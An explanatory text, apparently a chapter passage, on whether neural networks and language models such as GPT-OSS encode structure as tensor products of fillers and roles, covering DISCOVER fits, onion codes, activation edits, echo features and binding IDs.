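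Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into an activation pattern, and a decoder, which produces the output from that pattern. In most of the experiments both are recurrent networks, which, like Elman's, carry their state forward from one step to the next. Many are gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of its old value each unit keeps at each step.

### Replacing the encoder with a formula

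McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced a way of testing whether a trained network's patterns have the form of tensor products. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, call it DISCOVER. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose fillers and roles. The fillers are the items in the list. The roles are a guess about how the network keeps track of order, such as first, second and third.
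3. Give every filler and role a vector and compute W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ) + b for each list. Adjust the vectors, the matrix W and the constants b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's own patterns.
4. Feed the formula's patterns to the decoder in place of the encoder's, with no further training. The share of new lists for which the decoder still produces the entire correct output is the substitution accuracy.

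The matrix W allows for the possibility that a network uses a tensor product in a stretched or rotated form, or with its units in a different order. It also lets the tensor product differ in size from the network's activation pattern. A pattern over 127 units, for example, could not be a plain tensor product of any useful shape, because 127 is prime. In one set of trials in 2018, substitution accuracy never rose above 0.1 per cent without W and reached 99 per cent with it.

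If the roles are wrong, the decoder makes mistakes. Giving every item the same role amounts to plain summing, so the decoder cannot get both Q, M, Z and Z, M, Q right. A less obvious error is to count positions from the left when the network counts from the right. Counting from the left implies that

pattern(QMZ) − pattern(QS) + pattern(VS) = pattern(VMZ),

because Q is first in both of the lists that contain it and V is first in both of the others. For a network that counts from the right, Q is third in one list and second in the other, so the equation generally fails. The fitted vectors end up as a compromise that suits neither list.

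A low score therefore means either that the roles are wrong or that the network does not use a tensor product, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. Overly detailed roles also don't lower the score. If each role specifies an item's position from both ends, the formula can still fit a network that encodes position only from the left, by giving no weight to the position from the right.

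### The decoder and the task shape the code

In the 2018 experiments, GRUs with 60 units learned four tasks on lists of one to six digits. Interleaving means taking items alternately from the two ends of the list. The table shows each task's mean substitution accuracy (%) over five networks.

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Position from both ends | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
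| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |

The roles that fit best mostly match what the task requires. A network that reverses a list outputs the last item first, and its code represents each item's position counting from the right. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, so a formula with no positions fits almost as well as any other. McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks learn a structured code only when the task requires one. They suspected this was also why plain summing came close to the best fit for several sentence encoders of the time.

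The decoder mattered more than the encoder. When the decoder built its output as a tree, roles that gave an item's place in the tree reached 88 per cent on copying and left-to-right roles only 5 per cent, even though the encoder had read the list from left to right. This fits the earlier point that a pattern is a part only relative to the units that receive it. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder learns to produce patterns that the decoder can use.

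The method worked poorly on one kind of network, which paired an ordinary encoder with a decoder that worked through the list in both directions at once. This network copied 95 per cent of lists correctly, but none of the six kinds of role that the researchers tried raised the substitution accuracy above 40 per cent. They may have missed the right roles, but no one has found a tensor product that accounts for how this network copies lists.

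### Six networks, then 120

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse lists of exactly six items from a vocabulary of 20 symbols. For each task, they trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates and a second memory store. Each of the six networks had 256 hidden units and learned its task perfectly. Because every list had the same length, counting from the left was enough to identify a position.

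They call the fitted formula a tensor product encoder. Its mean substitution accuracy was 99.97 per cent, and its mean R², the share of the variation in the activations that the formula accounts for, was 0.94. For the simple recurrent network that reversed lists, R² was only 0.83, yet the decoder made no mistakes with the formula's patterns. The formula therefore missed about a sixth of the variation in that network's encoding, and the decoder did not need it.

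The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues extended the method beyond recurrent networks. The lists had one to six letters from an alphabet of 26, and the tasks were copying, reversing and interleaving. Besides GRUs, the researchers trained multilayer perceptrons, which take in the whole list at once, and two kinds of transformer. An ordinary transformer is a weak test because its encoder produces one pattern for each item and the decoder has access to all of them, so no pattern needs to hold more than one letter. The researchers therefore built a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder receives only the pattern at the first position, so that pattern must encode the entire list.

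They trained ten networks for each of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and fitted five kinds of role to each network. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, mean substitution accuracy was above 99 per cent for every combination except bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, where it was 97.3 per cent.

The other fits suggest that a formula needs more than many adjustable numbers to fit well. Roles defined by an item's two neighbours did worse in every combination than positions from both ends, even though they gave the formula 729 role vectors to adjust instead of 21. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles have equally many adjustable numbers, yet often got very different scores. Giving every letter the same role failed throughout, except in a separate set of networks that learned to sort.

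The 21 roles still leave the formula quite a lot of freedom. A position counted from both ends also fixes the length of the list, so "second of four" and "second of five" are different roles, and the formula doesn't require their vectors to be related. The fits show that the networks' codes distinguish positions in a regular way, but a simpler set of roles might describe some of these codes just as well. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to know whether networks use tensor products, not which ones.

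A good fit also does not show that a network multiplies vectors, because the formula describes the finished pattern and the encoder may produce it another way.

### Changing one letter

Substitution replaces the whole encoding, so it cannot show that the decoder responds to the parts separately. To test whether it does, the researchers edited single items. Given W, X, C, a network that reverses lists normally outputs C, X, W. The researchers subtracted the formula's vector for C in third place from the network's own encoding and added the vector for D in third place. The decoder should then output D, X, W.

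Such edits worked almost every time for the perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck transformers, on all three tasks. They changed every number in the pattern, so the letters were not stored in separate groups of units that the researchers could overwrite. These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the separate vectors exist only in the theorist's calculation. The researchers did calculate the vector for C in third place, but subtracting it removed C from the output and left the other letters unchanged.

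### Is it the same C in every position?

The fits and the edits could both have a disappointing explanation, which is that the network learned an unrelated pattern for each combination of a symbol and a list position, one for C in first place, another for C in second place and so on, and summed them. In Zhang and McCoy's experiment, each symbol and each position had a vector of 64 numbers, so their tensor product had 4,096. Because there were only 120 combinations, W can send each one to its own vector, unrelated to the others. The formula would therefore fit such a network too.

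A good fit shows that each item makes roughly the same contribution whatever the other items are. The network could easily have mixed the items, since a recurrent network applies a nonlinear function after each one. But a good fit does not show that C in first place and C in third place have anything in common. They could be unrelated primitives, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's John-agent and John-patient.

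McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding some combinations when they fitted the formula. For example, they left out every list with C in third place. The formula can predict the missing vector from the rest if the network combines a pattern for C with a pattern for third place in a regular way, but not if the network's patterns for C in different positions are unrelated.

The baseline for these results is demanding. Suppose a list contains three withheld combinations, and the formula gets all the other items right. The baseline assumes that the three leftover letters are also known, so that only their order has to be guessed, and one order in six is correct. With n withheld combinations, the baseline is 1/n!.

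As the number of withheld combinations grew, average accuracy stayed well above this baseline in every case except the ordinary transformers that interleaved lists. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent for some kinds of network but varied widely between repetitions for others. The researchers also ran the test on models whose inner structure they knew. The formula extended to withheld combinations in the models that bound letters to positions systematically, but not in the others.

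This is the best evidence in these experiments that training produces reusable parts, but it concerns the code rather than what the network can learn to do. The researchers withheld C in third place only from the formula. The network had been trained on lists with C in third place, so the experiment did not test it for strong systematicity in Hadley's sense. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional patterns only for the combinations they were trained on.

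### Storing position by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that looks quite different. They trained GRUs with between 48 and 1,024 units to repeat lists of up to nine items, drawn from 30 symbols. All the networks learned the task, although the two smallest sizes made a few mistakes. The researchers expected each position to have its own subspace, meaning a set of directions reserved for the item in that position.

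They tested this by copying the contents of the supposed subspaces from one list's pattern into another's and checking whether the right items changed. When that failed for smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring items. The third method, described below, assumes that the networks use size to represent an item's position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

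| Units | Subspace for each item | Subspace for each neighbouring pair | Position stored as size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The gates may explain why the results differ with network size. In the largest networks, the gates of different units closed abruptly at different points in the list, and each unit then kept what it had taken in. Separate groups of units therefore stored different positions, much as Balogh found in Chalmers's codes. In the 64-unit networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new item entered the same units at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off the items one layer at a time.

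For example, suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the first item is multiplied by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16, using the ratio of 0.4 from a toy model in the paper. The list aba becomes (1, 0) + (0, 0.4) + (0.16, 0) = (1.16, 0.4). The first number is larger, so the decoder outputs a. It then receives this output as its next input and subtracts a at full size, which leaves (0.16, 0.4). Now the second number is larger, so it outputs b and subtracts 0.4 times b. This leaves (0.16, 0), so it outputs the final a.

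All eight three-item lists have different patterns, but a single later unit cannot detect the second item.

| List | Pattern | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | (1.56, 0) | a |
| aab | (1.4, 0.16) | a |
| aba | (1.16, 0.4) | b |
| abb | (1, 0.56) | b |
| baa | (0.56, 1) | a |
| bab | (0.4, 1.16) | a |
| bba | (0.16, 1.4) | b |
| bbb | (0, 1.56) | b |

The two numbers always add up to 1.56, so any weighted sum of them either rises steadily down the table, falls steadily or stays the same. To detect *a* in second place, a unit would have to be on for two rows, off for the next two and then on again. No threshold on such a sum can produce that pattern.

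Real probes failed in the same way. A linear probe recovered the whole list from the 64-unit networks only 1 per cent of the time, and a probe with an extra layer managed 4 per cent. A probe that peeled off one item after another managed 97 per cent. The onion codes depended on feeding the decoder's output back into it. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks without this feedback, the networks did not learn onion codes, and a linear probe succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

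### Do the two findings conflict?

Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the view that networks represent everything by directions. Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can capture such structures. Some of their networks held items that linear probes could not reliably recover, yet the tensor product formula fitted those networks almost perfectly.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the onion code in the example is itself a tensor product. Its role vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, and three one-number vectors cannot be independent. So the code can be written as a sum of fillers bound to roles, even though a weighted sum cannot recover a filler from it. The trained networks had a separate scaling factor for each unit, which is also a special case of the formula with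 W. Csordás and colleagues themselves describe the step from the separate items back to the whole pattern as "a simple weighted sum".

The two groups also edited items in essentially the same way. To replace C with D in third place, Csordás and colleagues took the difference between a vector for D and a vector for C, scaled it for third place, and added it to the pattern. The other group made the same edit in the 2026 study, using their fitted formula. Successful edits therefore don't show whether a network uses an onion code or a separate subspace for each position. The GRUs in the 2026 study had 64 units and also received their own output, so some of them may well have used an onion code, although their lists were shorter.

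Limiting how many numbers each role vector contains sometimes makes it possible to tell the codes apart. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues did this for networks that reversed lists of up to six digits. Substitution accuracy was 99 per cent with six numbers per role, 67 per cent with five, 14 per cent with three and about 0.1 per cent with one. These networks evidently gave the six positions independent directions, which rules out a pure onion code with a single scale for each position. The networks' decoders didn't receive their own output, so the result agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found later.

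Zhang and McCoy's probe results hint at something closer to an onion code. In the GRU that reversed lists, a linear probe identified the sixth item every time but the first item only 58.7 per cent of the time. This decoder outputs the first item last, so an onion code would store it at the smallest size. In the GRU that copied lists, the probes did worst on the last two items but were still about 95 per cent accurate. Zhang and McCoy did not measure the sizes, so the onion code remains a guess.

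The two studies' results may conflict at 256 units, the size that Zhang and McCoy used. In networks of that size, Csordás and colleagues could swap neighbouring pairs but usually not single items, as if the network stored each pair as a unit. A formula that sums a separate vector for each item should not fit such a network well, yet it fitted Zhang and McCoy's copying GRU with 99.9 per cent accuracy. The longer lists and larger vocabulary in the earlier study may account for the difference. Alternatively, each item may add its own vector, with vectors for neighbouring positions sharing some directions. Swapping one item's directions would then disturb its neighbours, while swapping both pairs that contain the item would work.

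The two codes differ in how later units can use an item. If every position has its own directions, a single unit can respond to the fourth item immediately. In an onion code, the fourth item is in the pattern and an experimenter can replace it, but the decoder cannot read it until it has removed the first three. Csordás and colleagues accept that such a code suits a network that outputs a list in order but would not work as a general store from which a network could retrieve any item at any time.

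## Editing who did what inside a language model's sentence vector

Each list network learned a code for a single task. A language model's activations have to help predict whatever text comes next, and the roles that matter in a sentence include grammatical ones such as subject and object. McCoy and colleagues also tried to replace language models' activations with fitted tensor products, using seven models with public weights from the Gemma, GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. All seven had to run on a single graphics processor, so they are much smaller than today's leading models.

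### The vector at the full stop

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, but no designated vector for the whole sentence. The researchers chose the one at the full stop because these models read from left to right, so it is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence. To check that it does, they trained separate decoders to reconstruct the sentence from this vector alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", made from 80 occupations and 16 verbs, the decoders made no mistakes with any model at any of the layers tested. They usually got more than 85 per cent of noun lists exactly right, and more than half of a set of sentences with varied grammar.

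The researchers then fitted a formula with the roles subject, verb and object, and the decoders made no mistakes with its vectors either. But the "subject" role may represent a word's position rather than its grammatical function, because the subject of these sentences is always the second word. In the sentences with varied grammar, roles based on position fitted much better than roles based on grammatical function, even when new decoders had to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order.

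With the varied sentences, the decoders did better on the formula's vectors than on the models' own. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent, although the decoder had trained only on GPT-OSS's vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the models' vectors are imperfect tensor products and that the formula leaves out the noise. They see it as support for Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. This is plausible, but the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore a distinction that is blurred in the model's own vector. The 96 per cent accuracy therefore shows what kind of code the decoder relies on, but does not measure how much of the sentence GPT-OSS has kept.

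### Letting GPT-OSS answer from the formula

A separately trained decoder is a kind of probe, so it cannot show that the language model uses the same structure. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b produce the answers itself. It did six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, predicting the output of a short Python program, and three kinds of sentence rewriting (into the passive, into the present tense and into questions).

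The researchers used formulas to replace GPT-OSS's vectors for the input at all 25 layers, except those for the fixed instructions and examples. They assumed that each token's vector contains the earlier tokens as well as the token itself, so a word's role combined its own place with that of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" in the role of "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Its normal accuracy was 76 per cent on the logic task and at least 94 per cent on the others. Formulas that put only the current token into each vector worked less well.

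The researchers wrote the roles by hand for each task, and some tasks needed many, from 185 for arithmetic to 3,771 for code. These roles had less freedom to fit the data than their number suggests, because each role vector had only 50 numbers, so at most 50 of the 3,771 could be linearly independent. In the logic task, roles based on position alone were more numerous but did worse, so the number of roles can't explain that result.

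### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

The researchers then edited single parts of the encoding, as they had with the lists. Suppose the input is "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" and they want the model to behave as if the input were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so no filler has to change. The edit subtracts "clever" as the subject's adjective and adds it as the object's adjective.

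With invented vectors, let clever be (1, 1), the subject-adjective role (1, 1) and the object-adjective role (1, −1). Then

- clever ⊗ subject-adjective = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- clever ⊗ object-adjective = (1, −1, 1, −1)

and the edit adds (0, −2, 0, −2), whatever the nouns and the verb are. If polite is (1, −1), moving "polite" in the same way adds (0, −2, 0, 2). Each edit is the adjective's vector multiplied by the same difference between roles, (0, −2).

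In GPT-OSS, the edit involves many vectors, because the formula puts a trace of "clever" in every later token. At the full stop, for example, the edit replaces "subject adjective, as recorded at the full stop" with "object adjective, as recorded at the full stop". The researchers changed every vector that should differ according to the formula, at every layer. They counted an edit as successful if GPT-OSS then gave the right answer for the changed input, which in the present-tense task would be "The doctor helps the clever lawyer".

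They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and on average 90.3 per cent succeeded. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Edit | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present tense | Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |
| Arithmetic | Replace one number | 97.8 |
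| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| Code | Move a letter from one list to another | 95.0 |
| Code | Change which function the program calls | 95 |

The model often had to work out something the edit did not supply. When the researchers changed 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, the answer changed from −14 to −34. Moving a relative clause could require a verb to change from singular to plural. English past-tense verbs such as "helped" don't show number, so GPT-OSS could not copy the right form from the input and had to match the verb to the clause's new noun. Later processing therefore used the edited part much as it would have used the real one.

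GPT-OSS has no built-in position vectors in its residual stream. It uses position only when attention heads compare tokens. The edits therefore could not have worked by overwriting a built-in position label.

They might still have worked by changing a learned code for word order instead of grammar. The researchers tested this with pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions but between different grammatical roles:

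- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both cases "popular" goes from fifth to eighth place. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other. But these swapped edits never worked, while matching edits always did. With relative clauses, swapped edits sometimes worked. In the worst case they worked 39 per cent of the time in one direction and 61 per cent in the other, compared with at least 98 per cent for matching edits. GPT-OSS's encoding of these sentences evidently includes grammatical structure, with some word order mixed in.

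In another control, the researchers edited only the vectors at the words in question, not the words' traces at other tokens. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less often. So a word's identity is mostly stored at its own token, while its role is spread over many tokens. In this respect GPT-OSS is rather unlike Smolensky's examples, where a single vector represents the whole sentence. The researchers also edited single vectors at the full stop, and the decoders' output changed correctly almost as often as their normal accuracy allowed. But those edits only replaced nouns, and the decoders were not part of the language models.

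### Is "doctor as subject" a single feature?

Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation pattern is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If the concepts are just the words, the sum loses their arrangement. Treating "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" as two concepts, each with its own vector, fixes this. A tensor product also adds up one vector for each combination of word and role, so it fits this version of the hypothesis, but it further specifies how those vectors are related.

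Suppose that a model represents two nouns as follows.

| | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| nurse | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

In both rows, the object's vector is the subject's vector with its two numbers swapped. If "doctor" as object is (4, 1), we can predict that "doctor" as subject is (1, 4) without having seen it. We could not make this prediction if every combination were an atomic feature, meaning one with no such relation to the others.

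McCoy and colleagues think atomic features are unlikely in a language model because there would be too many. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, a model would need five million vectors, one for each word in each role, compared with 50,100 if it combined word vectors with role vectors. The main difficulty would be learning the five million vectors, because the model would need separate examples of each word in each role. Storing them would be easier, since superposition makes room for a great many directions.

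The researchers also tested this directly by withholding combinations from the formula, as they had with the lists of letters, but they did not withhold them from the language models. For instance, they could fit the formula to sentences that never had "scientist" as the subject and then test it on sentences that did.

The first attempts on vectors at the full stop had 0 per cent accuracy on five withheld combinations in all three models that the researchers used for tuning. Nothing had stopped the formula from learning a separate vector for each combination. The researchers then added a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary in the word and role vectors, and accuracy rose to between 86 and 90 per cent. The baseline, guessing the order of the five withheld words, would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The formula also beat the baseline at the middle layers of all seven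 models on other withheld combinations, which the researchers had not used to set the penalty.

The result is worth taking seriously even though the formula needs a penalty, because the penalty limits the formula but does not change the language models' vectors, and no formula can predict vectors that follow no rule. But the zeros show that a good ordinary fit is weak evidence that parts are reusable.

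For GPT-OSS's own answers, the formula also extended to withheld combinations in five of the six tasks. With two combinations withheld, guessing the order would succeed half the time. Accuracy in the tuning trials was 94 per cent for logic, close to 100 per cent for code and the three language tasks, and 43 per cent for arithmetic. The arithmetic result might mean that GPT-OSS stores "3 as the first number" and "3 as the second number" in less closely related ways, or that the researchers chose the wrong roles.

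The results for the language tasks are weaker evidence than they look. In the residual stream, "scientist" starts from the same vector whether it is the subject or the object, so the two representations share something even without any learned binding. The full stop is a harder test because it is the same token every time, so any information about "scientist" in its vector must have come from another position.

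### One matrix for each role

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how a transformer could build such codes without multiplying word vectors by role vectors. A network can represent an ordered pair of vectors x and y as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. In the lawyer and nurse example, A would leave the numbers as they are and B would swap them. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention layers do something similar, since an attention head passes what it copies through a fixed matrix. If one head copied subjects to the full stop and another copied objects, each role would have its own matrix, which would be the same for every noun.

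Fitting a tensor product cannot show whether a model uses this method or multiplication. For a fixed role r, the vector W(f ⊗ r) is some fixed matrix times f. Conversely, if each role vector has its own active unit, W can contain a different matrix for each role. McCoy and colleagues say their formula covers a broad family of binding methods, including the compressed tensor products of vector symbolic architectures. Which of these methods a model uses matters little to the question of constituents, because they all start from the same word vector whatever the word's role.

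### What a fixed template leaves unexplained

Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to the vectors of sentences of one form, "the linguist will see the student". They combined 77 occupations, each used as subject or object, with five verbs to make 29,645 sentences. They took the vectors from three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and from three language models, where they used the last layer's vector for the full stop.

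| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models score lower because nobody trained the vector at the full stop to represent a sentence. Only three words vary in the fixed template, and the formula uses the best-fitting contribution for each word in each role. Apart from fitting errors, the variation it misses must therefore depend on particular combinations of words. For example, the vector for a doctor helping a nurse might differ from the sum of what "doctor", "help" and "nurse" contribute in other sentences. The formula misses about a quarter to a third of the variation in the language models.

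The part the formula misses may be more than noise. At the last layer, a language model is about to predict the next word, which may well depend on who is helping whom. GPT-OSS could do six narrow tasks with vectors that left such effects out, but each task had an exact answer that depended only on the words and their arrangement. The experiments do not show how well it would write an ordinary next paragraph from the formula's vectors.

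### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy used the fitted formula mainly to connect methods that researchers usually apply separately, including the additive analogy. If a sentence's vector is a sum of contributions, changing the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer" should add the same vector whatever the verb and object are. The formula gives this vector as W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject). For a sample of such changes in ModernBERT, the differences between real sentence vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the formula's prediction.

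The formula also yields probes without further training. The subject probe approximately reverses W, unbinds the subject role and finds the closest word. On Qwen3-8B, this method identified 99.7 per cent of subjects and 98.3 per cent of objects, while ordinary trained probes identified 99.9 per cent of each. On ModernBERT, it identified only 89.6 per cent of subjects, while a trained probe identified 99.3 per cent.

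A similar calculation produces a sparse autoencoder with 159 features, one for each combination of word and role. Zhang and McCoy scored a feature by how often it was more active for a sentence that contained its combination than for one that did not. In GPT-OSS, the calculated features scored 99.9 per cent and those of an ordinary autoencoder 97.9 per cent. In ModernBERT, the scores were 99.8 and 72.5 per cent. The calculated features have an advantage, because the calculation starts with a list of the combinations, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to discover its features.

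The calculated autoencoder also reconstructed 98 per cent of the variation in OLMo-2-13B's vectors, although the formula accounted for only 64 per cent. The autoencoder starts from the model's own vector and can give each feature any strength, whereas the formula uses only three words, each marked as present or absent. Much of the variation the formula misses may therefore come from differences in how strongly the same features are active, which would fit the idea that the words affect one another's contributions.

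The last method was activation patching. Zhang and McCoy gave language models "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should be followed by "actor". In ordinary patching, they replaced one activation with the matching one from a run in which the subject was "linguist", and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". They then repeated the experiment, but calculated the replacement activation by exchanging the two nouns in the formula instead of recording it from the second run. In OLMo-2-13B, the effects of the two kinds of patch had a correlation of 0.9998 across all layers and token positions, and the correlations were even higher in the other two language models.

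This near-perfect agreement is less informative than it looks, because if the formula predicts the difference between two activations accurately, the calculated patch is almost the same vector as the ordinary one and should have almost the same effect. Patches at positions that carry no information about the subject should do nothing under either method, which raises the correlation further. The experiment does confirm that the formula captures the part of the difference that the model uses. But it swaps one noun for another in the same role, so it doesn't test whether the role is a separate component. McCoy and colleagues' edits test that better because they moved the same word to a new role.

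The other three methods have the same weakness. Analogies would work equally well if "doctor as subject" and "lawyer as subject" were atomic features, because everything else in the two sentences would still cancel out. Zhang and McCoy suggest that their probes are evidence for shared word vectors, since the subject and object probes use the same ones. But each word vector had at least 128 numbers for only 82 words, and each role vector had four numbers for three roles. The formula could therefore represent every combination separately, as McCoy and colleagues' formula could before they added the penalty.

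Zhang and McCoy's own evidence against atomic features comes from a smaller experiment on the three embedding models. They fitted the formula to sentences in which seven of the nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The average R² was 0.95 on sentences with at least one of these withheld combinations and 0.97 on sentences without them. If the formula had captured nothing about the withheld combinations, it should have missed most of the variation due to those nouns, so the small drop is good evidence of reusable word vectors. They did not run this test on the language models' sentence vectors, so the evidence there has to come from McCoy and colleagues' results.

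### One concept under several names

If language models do bind words to roles, lists of their features can be misleading. The autoencoder for the template sentences needs 159 features, but the tensor product needs only 82 word vectors, three role vectors and the matrix W. The autoencoder has separate features for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object", and nothing marks them as the same noun. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. They think sparse autoencoders and other methods that break activations into a dictionary of features are likely to produce them. They cite an autoencoder study that found separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no general feature for English prepositions.

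Echoes could also explain why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current token's vector t, producing t + As, where s is the previous token's vector. If v is the direction for toxic content, toxicity in the current word appears along v and toxicity in the previous word along Av. A probe trained at a harmless final word could learn only Av. Subtracting Av would then leave v unchanged, even though v might have more influence on the next word.

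Rare combinations raise the opposite problem, because an autoencoder may miss them. If a network can multiply any two of 1,000 features, it has a million possible products, and most of them may rarely occur in the autoencoder's training text. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". An autoencoder might find a feature for each word but miss their product, so anyone searching its dictionary would not find the combination. With a tensor product formula, researchers could calculate the missing vector from its two parts.

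Wattenberg and Viégas called these arguments conjectural in 2024, and the later fits make them more credible without confirming them. Zhang and McCoy scored their autoencoders only against combinations of a word and a role, so they could not have found that an autoencoder learns features for words alone instead. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a more direct test, looking for a single matrix that turns many of a dictionary's features into their echoes. For the template sentences, one matrix would have to turn each of the 77 occupations' subject features into the matching object feature. A researcher could estimate the matrix from some of the occupations and check it on the rest. With an ordinary dictionary, researchers would not need to specify the roles in advance, because each matrix that worked would be evidence of a role.

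## How language models keep track of which fact belongs to which name

The roles of subject and object distinguish the two nouns in "The spy helped the poet", but they don't determine who lives where in "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome", because both names are subjects of the same verb. Smolensky's example of two pairs of letters has the same problem. Yet a language model can correctly answer where Bob lives. Since this Bob appears only in the text the model was just given, the pairing must be stored in its activations rather than its weights.

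### A marker for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds matching markers to Alice and Paris, and a different set of matching markers to Bob and Rome. They called these markers binding IDs. For the k-th pair in the text, the activations are

- at the name: f(name) + b(k)
- at the attribute: g(attribute) + c(k)

where f and g give the content and b and c give the marker. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose marker goes with Bob's.

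Suppose, with invented vectors, that the third number is the marker:

- Alice = (2, 0, 1) and Paris = (1, 3, 1)
- Bob = (0, 2, −1) and Rome = (3, 1, −1)

Multiplying Alice's third number by each city's gives 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, so Alice is paired with Paris. Subtracting 2 from Paris's third number and adding 2 to Rome's swaps the cities' markers, so Alice is then paired with Rome. Swapping the names' markers as well restores the original pairs.

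Feng and Steinhardt made these exchanges in LLaMA-30b. Their texts placed two people in the capitals of two countries, and the model had to name one person's city. They could not observe a marker by itself, so they estimated the difference between two markers. They averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average at the first, which cancelled out the effects of the particular countries. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that were correct for the original text.

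| Intervention | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' markers | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the names' markers | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97 | 100 |

The scores near zero are better evidence than an ordinary drop in accuracy would be, because they show that the model consistently selected the other person's city. If it had only lost the pairing, it would have been right about half the time.

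### Content, position and order

If a marker is independent of what it marks, it should work equally well with new content. Feng and Steinhardt replaced all the activations at one country's name with those at the corresponding country's name in a text about other people. The model then assigned the new country to the original person, as the formula predicts.

They also tested whether the model uses position to match names with countries. Like GPT-OSS, LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, which keep position out of the residual stream, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. Shifting the two names until they had swapped places barely changed the answers. Shifting the countries had a small effect, which the researchers attribute to a general preference for whatever comes later.

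The position test shows only that the model later matches markers instead of locations, because the model had already written the markers when the researchers moved the activations. The markers could still record order, such as "first pair" or "second pair". Later studies concluded that they do, according to the short history in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), and researchers now often call them order IDs.

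An order marker would also explain why markers transfer between tasks. In texts about three people and their countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the markers and inserted marker differences measured elsewhere. Accuracy was 88 per cent with differences from the same task, 80 per cent with those from texts about favourite foods, and 71 per cent with those from texts about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, about the same as guessing. Weighted sums of markers also worked as markers, as long as the two pairs' markers were far enough apart.

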